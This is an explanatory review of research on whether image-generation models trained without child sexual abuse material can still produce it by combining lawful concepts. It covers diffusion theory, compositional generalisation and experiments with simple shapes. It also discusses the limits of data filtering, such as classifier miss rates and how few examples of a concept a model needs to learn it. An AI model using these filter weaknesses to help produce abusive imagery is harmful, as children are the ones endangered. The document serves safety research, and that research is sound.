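# Can an image model trained without harmful images still generate them? Evidence, and what it means for safety arguments based on training data

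## What "clean" means and what the safety argument claims

A text-to-image model is a computer program that turns a written description into a picture. Developers train these models on huge collections of captioned images, mostly from the web. Many developers remove illegal or unwanted images before training, because a model trained on one kind of picture can usually produce more of that kind. It is much less clear what happens when a kind of picture was missing from training, because image models regularly produce things that no training image showed. If those things can include prohibited pictures, a clean training set does not by itself make a model safe. The most important case is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual depictions of people under 18, which are illegal in most countries.

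The same question arises with harmless images. Suppose a model is trained on blue circles and red triangles, each labelled with its colour and shape, but no blue triangles. If someone then asks for a blue triangle, the model might return the nearest thing in its training set, a red triangle or a blue circle. It might return a smear, or it might return a blue triangle, in which case leaving blue triangles out of the training set did not prevent the model from generating one.

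In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this puzzle in an experiment with circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, making eight kinds of object. They reckoned that a model needs to train on at least four of the eight to learn how each property varies: the large red circle, the large red triangle, the large blue circle and the small blue circle, none of which is a blue triangle. They also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and showed why the answer is hard to predict for a real system. It could draw lizards in colours that, according to them, were missing from its training images. When they requested pandas in unusual colours, it tended to leave the panda unchanged and alter the background or lighting instead.

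### How a text-to-image model is built

The training data consists of images paired with captions. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) examined a version of Stable Diffusion trained on 160 million images, and developers now commonly use collections of billions.

Most research on these generators deals with diffusion models, which learn by removing noise from images. During training, the software adds random noise to an image from the collection, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to hide the picture completely. The model receives the noisy image with its caption and estimates the noise. The software compares that estimate with the noise it added, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the next estimate is slightly better. This repeats many times, across the whole collection and at every level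 of noise.

To make a new image, the finished model starts from pure noise. It estimates the noise, removes some of it, and repeats this step until an image is left. Different starting noise gives a different image for the same text. Researchers call the text the condition, meaning the input that determines what the model draws. The model uses it at every step, so the same starting noise becomes a dog with one caption and a cat with another.

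*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system as having three parts: a text encoder, which turns the caption into numbers; an autoencoder, which compresses images and expands them again; and the denoising network in between. Training all three from scratch is expensive, so developers usually take the text encoder and the autoencoder ready-made and train only the denoising network. The ready-made parts were trained on their own datasets, which complicates any statement about what "the training data" lacked.

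The training procedure has no step that stores images, and the model would not have room for most of them. The Stable Diffusion version in the study by Nasr and colleagues has 890 million parameters, fewer than six for each training image, while a single image at the size they used contains 786,432 numbers. Most of what the model retains must therefore be regularities that many images share, such as the look of fur or the way a shadow falls. These regularities can also appear in pictures that nobody ever took.

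### Copies, new combinations and things outside the data

Some outputs are memorised copies that reproduce a training image exactly or nearly so. Nasr and colleagues measured the pixel-by-pixel distance between images and set a strict limit of 0.15 for what counted as a copy. They searched where copies were most likely, generating 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training set. From these 175 million outputs they recovered 94 training images within the limit, and inspection by eye brought the total to 109. Stable Diffusion also draws a recognisable Barack Obama, but the picture they examined was more than 0.3 from every training image, so it didn't count as a copy.

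How much a model copies depends heavily on how many images it learned from. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained small diffusion models on parts of a standard collection of tiny photographs and generated 500 pictures from each model. With 100 training images, 483 of the 500 pictures were copies. With 500 training images, 103 were copies, and with 1,000, there were two copies in one run and six in another. Training three times as long on the 1,000 images raised the number to 24, while models trained on 2,000 images or more produced no copies. But large systems still copy particular images. When Majhi and Bagchi audited Stable Diffusion on a benchmark of 61 images already suspected of being memorised, their test identified 36 as memorised. They had set the test so that at most about one in twenty of the images it identified would be false alarms.

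A blue triangle from a model trained without one is a different case, because both its colour and its shape occurred in training and only the pairing is new. Producing such a combination correctly is called compositional generalisation. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, using the 32 combinations of four shapes and eight colours. They trained models on some of the combinations and requested the rest. Every colour and every shape appeared somewhere in training, so each missing combination tested a new pairing rather than a new colour or shape. The models mostly drew the missing pairs correctly.

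An output can also lie outside the range of the training data, and generating it successfully is extrapolation. Sethi and colleagues trained models on circles with a radius between 5 and 20 pixels. A request for a radius of 12.5 falls between training sizes, while a request for 25 requires extrapolation. Their models became unreliable once the requested radius was a few pixels above the largest in training. Shapes have no such scale, but a comparable case would be a model trained only on circles and triangles generating a hexagon.

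In experiments with geometric figures, the experimenter knows which class an output belongs to because they chose the training set. With a web-scale collection, this is often a matter of judgement, and the output is usually judged to be a new combination of familiar elements. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) points out that large models may already have been trained on so many basic elements that many apparently novel requests are closer to unseen combinations than to entirely unseen concepts. For example, an avocado-shaped armchair is unusual, but avocados and armchairs are both common in photographs.

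### Two meanings of "clean"

Creţu and colleagues define a concept as a property that an image either shows or does not show. By this definition, "blue", "triangle" and "blue triangle" are all concepts, so a training set can contain any number of blue things and triangles but no blue triangles. "Clean" can describe a set like this or one that lacks the parts as well, so it helps to have separate words for the two.

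A training set is *target-clean* if it contains no examples of the prohibited content. If blue triangles were prohibited, a set of blue circles and red triangles would be target-clean. A training set is *component-clean* if it also lacks at least one of the lawful concepts that make up the prohibited content. In this example, the developer would have to delete every triangle or everything blue. Either deletion would also remove every blue triangle, so a component-clean set is always target-clean, but a target-clean set may not be component-clean. Component-cleaning also removes far more permitted content, since deleting every triangle removes the red ones too.

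Neither term means "no known examples were found", which is what a developer can usually report. One common method compares a digital fingerprint of each image, called a hash, with a list of fingerprints of material that investigators have already identified. The makers of LAION-5B, a public collection that developers have used to train image generators, removed CSAM by matching hashes and searching for keywords. Hash matching cannot catch an illegal image that no investigator has catalogued. Automated classifiers, which judge an image by its content, can catch new material but miss some of it. Creţu and colleagues tried more than 20 methods for spotting children, and the best found 94% of them. In a collection of billions, that rate would miss millions of pictures. A search that finds nothing is evidence that a set is target-clean, and the strength of that evidence depends on the search.

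These distinctions matter for CSAM because of how the law defines it. *Definitions for chapter*, section 2256 of the U.S. federal criminal title, defines a minor as any person under eighteen and separately lists what counts as sexually explicit conduct. The offence category, which the statute still calls "child pornography", requires both. It includes computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer would take to show a real minor. The prohibited content is therefore a combination of two components, like the blue triangle. Children appear lawfully in many family photographs, school pictures and advertisements, and sexual images of adults are lawful in many places and common on the web. A developer could remove every piece of CSAM from a collection and still train on both components.

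*Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a guide by the child-safety non-profit Thorn, All Tech Is Human and several AI companies, warns that some models can combine adult sexual content with ordinary depictions of children even without CSAM in the training data. It describes when and how models do this as an open area of research. Because of this risk, the guide asks all developers to detect and remove CSAM, which aims at a target-clean training set. It separately asks developers of open-source models to keep pictures of children out of any training set that includes adult sexual content, which aims at a component-clean one. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, also lists removal and separation as distinct steps in its published commitments, *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*.

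Building a component-clean set requires deciding what the components are. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out children, partly because "a person under 18" is a narrower and less ambiguous category than "sexually explicit conduct". They still had to count paintings, sculptures and pictures of only part of a body as depictions of a child, since a model could otherwise combine the form from an artwork with the surface from a photograph. In experiments with coloured shapes, the experimenter fixes the list of components in advance, but photographs have no such list, so a set that is component-clean under one way of dividing up the content may not be under another.

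### The argument in its bare form

The data-based safety argument runs from the contents of a training set to the limits of a model. Stripped down, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. *The data premise:* the training set contained no example of the prohibited content.
2. *The model premise:* a model produces only what its training set showed it.
3. *Conclusion:* the model cannot produce the prohibited content.

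The logic is sound, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise. Different kinds of evidence bear on each.

Auditors can test the data premise by checking the training set with hash matching, classifiers or human review. If a model outputs a near-copy of a picture, that is strong evidence that the picture was in the training set, but the absence of copies is very weak evidence that it wasn't. Majhi and Bagchi trained a model on 50,000 photographs, their largest training set, and found no copies among the 500 pictures they generated with it. For an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change, the premise covers only the data used before release, not the fine-tuning (further training) that other people may do later.

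Testing the model premise requires a different test, in which researchers request something they know was missing from the training data. Experiments with coloured shapes do this, as do studies that remove a concept from a collection of photographs and train a new model on the rest. Mathematical theory can add a reason to expect one result or the other. Released generators provide weaker evidence because, as Sethi and colleagues point out, nobody outside the company controls what such a model trained on, so a correct picture may come from generalisation or from the retrieval of a familiar pattern. For example, a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair refutes the model premise only if the training data contained no such armchair.

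If "showed" in that premise refers to whole pictures, the premise means that models can only copy, and the portrait of Obama is already evidence against it. If it refers to the components of pictures, the premise is easier to believe, but a target-clean set no longer supports the conclusion because it may contain all the components. A developer with a component-clean set can argue more narrowly that, because one component was absent from training, the model cannot produce it or any combination that needs it. A model that drew blue triangles after training on blue circles and red triangles would not refute this argument, but a model that drew triangles after training on a set with none would.

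There are two obstacles to testing the conclusion directly by trying to make the finished model produce the content. For CSAM, the attempt may itself break the law, so researchers use a stand-in concept, a harmless combination with the same structure. Creţu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses. The second obstacle exists even for harmless concepts. A tester would have to try every possible text with every possible starting noise, which Creţu and colleagues call infeasible, and they say theory is not yet mature enough to provide a proof instead. They therefore measure how many attempts a user needs before success becomes likely. This number can be smaller than intuition suggests. If a model draws a blue triangle correctly once in a hundred attempts, a user who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one.

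## Theory: how diffusion models produce images they were never shown

A diffusion model that learned its training task perfectly could only reproduce its training images. Real models generate new images because they learn the task imperfectly, and much of the theory tries to explain why their errors produce sensible images rather than nonsense.

### Why a perfect learner would only copy

Treat a clean image x₀ as a long list of pixel values. In the noising step, the training software shrinks those values towards zero and adds noise:

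xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · η

The noise η consists of one random number per pixel, drawn from a bell curve, and αₜ sets how much image and noise are in the mixture. The image is clean at αₜ = 1 and entirely noise at αₜ = 0. At αₜ = 0.5, the software multiplies both the image and the noise by about 0.71.

At any given noise level, some noisy images are more probable than others. If the training set contains only cats, the probable ones are faint cats under noise. Write pₜ(x) for the probability of a noisy image x. The score is the direction in which x must change to become more probable:

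sₜ(x) = ∇ log pₜ(x)

The symbol ∇ stands for a list with one entry per pixel, and each entry gives how fast the logarithm of the probability rises as that pixel's value increases. A diffusion model usually estimates noise rather than a score, but the score equals the average noise that could have produced x, divided by −√(1 − αₜ). Removing the estimated noise therefore moves the image in the direction of the score.

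Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin from a result that earlier researchers had established: for a finite training set, the exact score has a simple formula. Call the training images y₁, y₂ and so on. Every noisy image began as one of them, so pₜ is a sum of bell curves, one centred on each shrunken training image. Its score is

sₜ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · (√αₜ · yᵢ − x) / (1 − αₜ)

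Each term in the sum is an arrow from the current noisy image to one shrunken training image. The weight wᵢ(x) is the probability that x began as the image yᵢ. The weights add up to 1, and nearby images get more weight than distant ones:

wᵢ(x) ∝ exp(−‖x − √αₜ · yᵢ‖² / 2(1 − αₜ))

So the exact score is a weighted average of arrows, and every arrow ends at a training image.

A small example shows what happens when a model follows this score. Suppose the training set has two one-pixel images, one black (−1) and one white (+1), and the noisy pixel currently has the value 0.2. At αₜ = 0.5, the white image has a weight of 64%. At αₜ = 0.9, when most of the noise is gone, the same pixel value gives the white image a weight of 98%. In a real run, the pixel would also have moved towards white by then, which would raise the weight further and strengthen the pull towards white. This feedback continues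 until one training image has all the weight and the output is a copy of it. Photographs have thousands of pixels and lie much further apart than these two images, so according to Kamb and Ganguli, one training image dominates very early in the process.

Even with a billion training images, a perfect learner could output only those images. The data-based safety argument works for this hypothetical model, because if the training set is target-clean then so is every output. The models that Majhi and Bagchi trained on 100 photographs came close to it, producing copies of their training images. But the copies disappeared with larger training sets, so something must have kept the networks trained on those sets from learning the exact score.

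### Mixing patches from different images

Kamb and Ganguli propose that the network's design prevents it from learning the exact score. Many diffusion models use convolutional networks, which compute each output pixel from a limited window of nearby pixels (locality) and apply the same calculation at every position (equivariance). A network with these two properties can't compute the exact score, because the weight wᵢ(x) depends on the whole image. Kamb and Ganguli therefore worked out the best approximation such a network could learn.

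The formula for the best local network resembles the exact formula, with patches in place of whole images. For each pixel, the network compares the small patch around it with patches from the training set, weights the training patches by how closely they match, and moves the pixel towards the centre pixels of the best matches. Each pixel has its own weights, so different parts of the picture can move towards different training images.

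With equivariance alone, a network could produce only shifted copies of its training images. With locality alone, it could mix patches from different images, but each patch would have to stay in its original position. With both, any patch from any training image can end up anywhere, and Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic. Real networks usually surround the image with zeros, which lets them detect when a patch is near an edge, so patches at the corners and edges of a generated image tend to come from the corners and edges of training images.

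The number of possible mosaics grows exponentially with the number of patches. Suppose two training images differ in all four of their patches. If each patch of a new image can come from either original, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 mosaics, and 14 of them are new. With 100 patches there are more than 10³⁰.

The process can't produce every mosaic, however, because neighbouring patches overlap and have to agree. Kamb and Ganguli prove that, if the process settles on a final image, each pixel in it has exactly the value at the centre of the training patch that best matches the pixel's surroundings, out of all the training patches available at that position.

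Shrinking each patch to a single pixel shows the effect on the 16 mosaics. One training image is then a square of four black pixels and the other a square of four white ones. A pixel's surroundings are the pixel itself and the two that share an edge with it. In the training images, these surroundings are always all black or all white, so a pixel in a generated image must have the colour of the majority in its surroundings, which means that at least one of its two neighbours must match it. This rules out the eight images with one odd pixel and the two chequerboards. The two originals remain, along with four new images that each have a black half and a white half, down from 14 new images without this rule.

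Kamb and Ganguli's own example also has one black and one white training image, but with many more pixels and three-by-three-pixel surroundings. The surviving images are irregular blotches of black and white, and there are still exponentially many of them.

Agreement can also spread further than one patch, because each pixel affects its neighbours, which affect theirs at the next step. *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory* (Neogi and Iqbal, 2026) studied this spread in convolutional models with a method from physics. On a toy grid and on handwritten digits, the information shared by two separate points grew as a simple model of random motion predicted.

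The patch formula is precise enough to test against real networks image by image. Kamb and Ganguli trained two standard convolutional designs, a ResNet and a U-Net, on four collections of small images. They gave each trained network and the formula the same 100 samples of starting noise and compared the resulting pictures pixel by pixel. Their measure, r², is 1 when the prediction is perfect. As a baseline they ran the same comparison with the exact score, which can only copy. The ResNet gave these median values:

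| Training images | Patch formula | Exact score (copying) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Items of clothing | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Photographs in ten categories | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.96 | 0.47 |

The gap is widest for the photographs and narrowest for the clothing, where pictures are so alike that even a copy of the wrong item scores fairly well. The U-Net's outputs were slightly less predictable, with medians between 0.89 and 0.93. For faces, the version of the formula that keeps patches in their original positions matched the U-Net best. Kamb and Ganguli suggest this is because eyes, noses and mouths appear in much the same places throughout that collection.

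The formula depends partly on the networks it predicts, because Kamb and Ganguli had to measure how large a patch each network used at each noise level. The patches began large and shrank to three pixels by three at the end. This shrinking explains a familiar kind of error, such as the three-legged trousers that the trained networks sometimes drew. Once the patches were less than about five pixels across, distant parts of a garment developed separately, so nothing constrained the number of legs. The formula produced the same three-legged trousers from the same noise.

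These results hold for purely convolutional models. Many image generators also contain attention layers, which violate the locality assumption by letting every part of an image influence every other part. When Kamb and Ganguli applied their formula to one such network, trained on the ten-category photographs, the median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for copying. In many of these pictures, the network seemed to have formed a recognisable object from the mosaic that the formula predicted. Kamb and Ganguli leave a full account of attention to future work.

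Patch mosaics explain how a network can produce an image that was not in its training set, but not how a caption leads to a particular image. Kamb and Ganguli's networks took at most a category label as input, not a caption. Some combinations also cannot be assembled from patches of the training images. If a training set contains only blue circles and red triangles, every corner in it is red, so a network has no blue corner to copy when making a blue triangle.

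### Why local rules come before global ones

To draw the right number of trouser legs, a model has to follow a rule about parts of the image that are far apart. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) calculated how much data a diffusion model needs to learn such rules. Nobody has a list of the rules for photographs, so they used an artificial language whose rules are all known.

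Each sequence in this language starts as a single hidden symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with a short string of lower-level symbols, further rules replace each of those, and so on down to the visible symbols at the bottom. A picture has a loosely similar structure: scenes are made of objects, objects of parts, and parts of textures. Each hidden symbol can be replaced by any of m equally likely strings, which Favero and colleagues call synonyms. Each level has v different symbols.

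A model is given only the bottom row and has to infer the rest. Synonyms appear in the same contexts, much as "sofa" and "couch" do in English, so the model can use context to group the lowest strings. It can then treat each group as a single symbol and look for patterns among the groups. Rules higher in the hierarchy are harder to learn because they connect symbols that are further apart, which leaves fainter statistical traces.

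The amount of data follows from comparing the trace with the random fluctuations in a finite training set. For a rule at level ℓ, the trace has a typical size of 1/√(v³ · m^(ℓ+2)). With P training examples, the fluctuations have a typical size of 1/√(v² · m · P). The trace becomes detectable when the two are about equal, which happens at

P ≈ v · m^(ℓ+1)

Each step up the hierarchy therefore multiplies the required data by m. (The formula applies from the second level upwards. The model simply has to memorise the valid strings at the bottom, which takes about v · m examples.)

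A model can learn the rules from a small fraction of the language. For example, a language might have 20 symbols at each level, three levels of rules, and ten synonyms for each hidden symbol, each a string of two symbols. Every sequence then has eight visible symbols and results from seven choices of rule, so there are 20 × 10⁷, or 200 million, possible sequences. By the formula, learning all the rules takes around 20 × 10⁴, or 200,000, examples, ignoring constant factors. That is 0.1% of the possible sequences, and a model that has learned the rules can produce valid sequences from the other 99.9%. Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), presents this slow growth in the required data as the mechanism that makes learning from such complex data feasible.

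To test the calculation, Favero and colleagues trained convolutional diffusion models on different amounts of the artificial language. They generated 1,024 sequences from each model and counted how many obeyed the rules at each level. The models needed more data to learn the higher-level rules than the low-level ones, in about the amounts predicted. Because the networks were large enough to memorise the training sets, the researchers stopped training before that could happen and checked that the outputs weren't copies.

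Favero and colleagues found the same order in models trained on natural data. A text model produced jumbled text after 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). After a billion, it combined words correctly over short stretches but didn't form coherent sentences, and after ten billion it stayed coherent for longer. An image model with attention layers, trained on small photographs, first produced textures, then patches of colour and vague structures. After about a million examples it produced object-like parts that didn't fit together, and by the end of training it produced coherent scenes. Favero and colleagues also used a separate image-recognition network to compare the generated images with real photographs. The match in simple local features settled first, and the match in more abstract features settled later. These results support the order of learning, but they can't confirm the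 formula, because nobody knows how many levels or synonyms a photograph has.

The amount of training therefore matters, as well as the content of the training data, when making claims about what a model can't draw. In the artificial language, a model that produces only broken versions of an unseen sequence may produce a correct one after further training, even if the new data doesn't include that sequence.

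### Adding the scores of two concepts

For a caption that appears in the training data, the exact score is the weighted average of arrows to the training images with that caption. If no training image has the caption "blue triangle", there is nothing to average, so the training task doesn't determine whether the model should draw a blue triangle, a copy of a training image or a smear. The result depends on how the network extends what it learned from other captions.

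The simplest extension is addition. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, derived a score for two concepts together from the scores for each one alone. Let a be "blue", let b be "triangle", and let x be an image. The derivation has four steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, p(x | a, b) is proportional to p(x) · p(a, b | x).
2. Assume that the two concepts are independent once the image is given, so that p(a, b | x) = p(a | x) · p(b | x).
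3. By Bayes' rule again, p(a | x) is proportional to p(x | a) / p(x), and likewise for b. Substituting both gives p(x | a, b) ∝ p(x | a) · p(x | b) / p(x).
4. Take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and then the gradient, which removes the constants.

The result is

score(a and b) = score(a) + score(b) − score(no condition)

The subtraction is needed because the scores for "blue" and "triangle" both include whatever makes an image look like an image, and just adding them would count that part twice.

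Liu and colleagues built a generator that does this addition at every denoising step, with an adjustable weight for each concept. They trained it on computer-made scenes of one to five simple objects, with each label giving the position of only one object. When they requested three objects at specified positions, its accuracy was 24.02% higher than that of the best alternative method.

Adding exact scores for "blue" and "triangle" can fail to produce a blue triangle if the training set is incomplete. This can happen even though the independence assumption seems reasonable for a clear picture of a blue triangle, which already shows both properties, so learning one adds nothing about the other. Suppose colour runs from −1 (red) to +1 (blue), shape runs from −1 (circle) to +1 (triangle), and a model learns the exact scores from red circles, red triangles and blue circles. Every blue object in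 the training set is a circle, so the score for "blue" pulls the colour towards +1 and the shape towards −1. Every triangle is red, so the score for "triangle" pulls the colour towards −1 and the shape towards +1. The pulls cancel, and the process ends near the midpoint of both scales, with an object halfway between red and blue and halfway between a circle and a triangle.

If the training set had contained all four combinations of color and shape in equal numbers, each word's score would have affected only its own property, and adding the scores for "blue" and "triangle" would have produced a blue triangle. But the training set would then already have included blue triangles. To produce a new combination by addition, the network has to learn a score for "blue" that doesn't affect shape, even though every blue object in the training set was a circle.

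Noise can also break the independence assumption. In a half-noised picture, an object's colour and shape may both be hard to make out. If most triangles in the training set are red, then learning that the object is a triangle changes the odds on its colour, so the two properties are no longer independent given the picture. The formula can therefore be correct for clean images but wrong at intermediate noise levels, which the generator has to pass through to reach a clean image. For pure noise, the formula is trivially correct because all the scores are the same.

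*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) shows that the formula holds at every noise level when each concept controls a separate set of pixels, as with a ball on the left of a picture and a cube on the right. Because the noise on each pixel is independent, combining the concepts and then adding noise gives the same result as adding noise and then combining them. When concepts share pixels, as the colour and shape of a single triangle do, the order can matter, and the sum of the scores may not lead to the intended image. The paper's term for a correct combination is a projective composition, which roughly means that the image matches each concept on the part that the concept controls.

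### When each part of an image depends on one condition

An ordinary image generator computes a single score from the whole caption instead of adding separate scores, so the network has to learn which part of the caption matters for each part of the image. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) worked out what form that single score must take for the model to combine conditions correctly.

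Bradley defines a *local conditional score* as one in which the score at each pixel depends on only some of the other pixels and only some of the conditions. For example, if the conditions are a ball on the left and a cube on the right, the score at each pixel on the left would depend on the condition for the ball but not the one for the cube. Bradley proves that a model has a particular score of this kind exactly when its images divide into separate regions, each controlled by at most one condition and independent of the rest.

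The proof works in both directions. If the regions are independent, the probability of the whole image is a product with one factor for each region, and adding noise independently to each pixel preserves this form. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The score at a pixel is the rate of change of that sum as the pixel changes, so terms that don't contain the pixel drop out, and the score depends only on the pixel's own region and that region's condition.

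Conversely, suppose the score at each pixel does not depend on pixels in other regions. The log probability must then be a sum of separate terms, one for each region, because any term that mixed two regions would make the score in one depend on pixels in the other. The probability is therefore a product of one factor per region, so the regions are independent.

This structure would also let a model learn to draw a blue triangle from only red circles, red triangles and blue circles, because the colour part of the score would respond only to the colour word and the shape part only to the shape word. But Bradley's theorem doesn't show that training will produce such a score. It assumes probabilities for every combination of conditions, including combinations that never occurred in training, whose probabilities the training set can't determine.

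Bradley tested the idea on CLEVR, a system for generating scenes of simple objects in different places, shapes and colours. The models trained on 500,000 scenes each of one, two and three objects, with the objects' positions given as the condition. Bradley then requested scenes with more than three objects. The models had the same architecture and training images and differed only in how they received the positions. One received a grid marking every object, another a grid marking one object chosen at random, and a third a list of coordinates.

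| Positions given to the model | Most objects reached by the standard network | Most objects reached with locality enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Grid marking every object | 7 | not tested |
| Grid marking one object | 2 | 9 |
| List of coordinates | 3 | 9 |

The model with the full grid went well past its training range. When Bradley requested seven objects, 808 of 1,024 pictures had exactly seven and another 205 had six. The models that received one position or a list did not reach four. Measurements of the networks matched the theory. In the model that succeeded, the score near each requested position depended mostly on that position, especially at high noise, when the layout of the scene takes shape. In the two that failed, the score either depended on distant positions or did not change with the request. Across a wider set of models, those that relied more on nearby conditions also handled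 more objects, and in some of them both properties developed together during training.

This pattern could have had another cause, so Bradley modified the network to denoise the image in overlapping patches, with each patch receiving only the positions that fell inside it. With the same training images and the same single label per scene, the limit rose from two objects to nine. When Bradley enlarged the patches to cover the whole image, the original failure returned, which is good evidence that locality made the difference. Even a modified network trained only on scenes with one object could draw up to five, although some of them merged. The standard network with the same training always drew one.

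The figure of nine comes from a lenient measure. Bradley counted a model as reaching a number if it drew that many objects at least half the time and came within two of it at least 90% of the time. When asked for nine objects, the repaired model drew exactly nine in only 351 of 1,024 pictures and ten in 317, so the measure must have accepted pictures with too many. The repaired list model also often put objects in the wrong places. Still, neither model had previously got beyond three, and the improvement is much larger than any overcount.

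Bradley's regions of pixels suit objects in separate places, but not many other combinations. In a picture of a watercolour cat, for example, the style affects every pixel. Bradley suggests that in such cases the concepts may be separate among the network's internal features, which represent properties such as style and content. If they are, the same theorem applies. These combinations are harder to learn, however, because the network must also learn to convert pixels into features and back, and the right conversion changes with the noise level.

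Bradley looked for both kinds of separation in SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. The score at each point depended mainly on nearby pixels, particularly at low noise, but it did not depend mainly on the relevant words. When Bradley requested a horse between a dog and a cat, each word's influence was almost the same across the picture. SDXL also rarely put all three animals in the right places.

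To examine the internal features, Bradley measured how each of 24 short prompts changed the network's internal activity, then compared the changes. The prompts fell into four groups: animals, art styles, foods and accessories. If two concepts were completely separate, the similarity between their changes would be zero. The average similarity was between 0.41 and 0.47 within a group and between 0.27 and 0.33 across groups, so concepts from different groups overlapped less than concepts from the same group but were far from separate. The ratio of the two similarities was between 1.4 and 1.6, compared with 1.42 for pixels, so at the lower end the features were no better separated than the pixels. Even a high ratio wouldn't prove separation, because the test checks a condition that is necessary for separation but not sufficient. Bradley describes the SDXL experiments as only suggestive.

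Nobody outside the company knows exactly what SDXL was trained on, so Bradley repeated the analysis on a smaller model with a known training set of photographs from Flickr. The ratios were similar, between 1.49 and 1.68. This model could draw a cow jumping over a candlestick, a combination that Bradley reports was definitely absent from its training set.

Researchers also disagree about where locality comes from. Kamb and Ganguli attribute it to the design of convolutional networks. Bradley reports that Lukoianov and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the statistics of images instead. If they are right, networks without built-in locality could learn it too, and changing the architecture would not reliably prevent new combinations. Bradley thinks both causes probably play a part.

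### Whether theory can test a particular model

Suppose a developer has trained a large image generator without any pictures of a child wearing glasses and wants to calculate whether it can draw one. The patch formula would require every patch in the training set and measurements of the trained network. It would then predict one picture for one sample of starting noise, and only roughly if the network used attention. The formula from Favero and colleagues requires the number of levels and synonyms in the data, which are known for their artificial language but not for photographs.

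To apply Bradley's theorem, a developer would have to find the internal features that represent "child" and "glasses" and show that they are independent. Bradley points out that no practical algorithm can test independence between so many variables, so the SDXL experiments had to use a rough substitute. That substitute can show that two concepts are not fully separate, but that wouldn't prove the model can't combine them, since SDXL combines many concepts whose features overlap. No formula yet predicts whether a large model can generate what a caption describes, so researchers have to test this by experiment.

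## Experiments with simple shapes: which unseen combinations a model can draw

Many researchers generate their training images with a short program so that they can be sure a combination was missing from training. The program places a shape of a chosen colour and size on a plain background and records those choices as the label. Searching a web collection's captions for "blue triangle" wouldn't give the same certainty, because it would miss any blue triangle that its caption doesn't mention. Simple shapes also make scoring easier, because researchers can check with a few measurements whether an output is a triangle and whether it is blue.

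### Four classes in training, four held back

Okawa and colleagues designed an experiment with eight classes of circle and triangle, which later studies have built on. The training set of 5,000 images contained four of the classes: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. (One list in the paper describes the small circles as blue, but the results make sense only if they were red.) The model received a three-part code for shape, colour and size instead of a caption, so that a poor text encoder could not cause a failure.

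The *concept distance* between two classes is the number of properties in which they differ. A large blue triangle differs from a large red triangle only in colour, so it is at distance 1 from the training set. A small red triangle and a small blue circle are also at distance 1. A small blue triangle differs from every training class in at least two properties, so it is at distance 2.

The model learned the classes in order of distance. After about four passes through the training set, it drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but until about the tenth pass it made most things red, the majority colour in training. Around the twentieth pass, it began to use blue for the unseen classes at distance 1. Small blue triangles appeared quite suddenly around the fortieth pass. Okawa and colleagues believe this was the first demonstration of perfect compositional generalisation on an image task.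 When they added a fourth property, a black or white background, the unseen classes again appeared in order of distance.

### Why the ability appears suddenly

Okawa and colleagues scored each output with three classifiers, one each for shape, colour and size. Each classifier gave the probability that its property was correct, and the score was the product of the three probabilities. A model that guesses every property has a probability of 0.5 for each, so it scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. At 0.7 for each property the score is 0.343, and at 0.9 it is 0.729. An average of the three probabilities would rise evenly, from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9.

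The effect is stronger when the model learns one skill later than the others. If shape and size are both at 0.99 and colour is at 0.05, the product is 0.049, and any further increase depends almost entirely on colour. This happened with the small blue triangle. The model had learned shape and size early, so when it learned to change the colour, the whole combination appeared at once.

Okawa and colleagues also give a simple formula for this. Suppose a combination needs n separate abilities, and at each step of training the model has a probability p of acquiring each one it still lacks. The probability that it has all of them after t steps is

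P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

If a model has a 5% chance of learning each ability at each step (p = 0.05), it has a 40% chance of having any one ability after 10 steps, but only a 6% chance of having all three that it needs. After 60 steps, those chances rise to 95% and 87%. The number of steps needed grows more slowly than the number of abilities. Reaching a 90% chance takes 45 steps for one ability, 66 for three and 79 for six. The formula assumes that the model learns each ability independently and never forgets one, but real training is less orderly.

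The product is the sensible measure for anyone who wants a small blue triangle, because the size, color and shape must all be right. But it is a poor early warning, because a test halfway through training could find almost no correct small blue triangles even if the model lacked only one of the skills needed to draw them reliably.

### Rare concepts and concepts that never vary alone

In another experiment, Okawa and colleagues varied the number of images in a single training class from 0 to 300. Large blue circles were the only blue objects in the training set. With none of them, the set was component-clean for blue triangles, and the model did not learn to change an object's colour. About ten were enough for it to learn this quickly. The model learned to change shape only once the number of large red triangles had passed a higher threshold. In both cases, drawing the unseen classes correctly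 took more examples than drawing the training classes.

Okawa and colleagues suggest that developers might not need perfect filters, since a model may fail to learn a harmful concept if few enough examples of it remain in the training data. But in their experiment the threshold was about ten examples for one concept and higher for another, so developers cannot safely apply a threshold measured on one concept to another.

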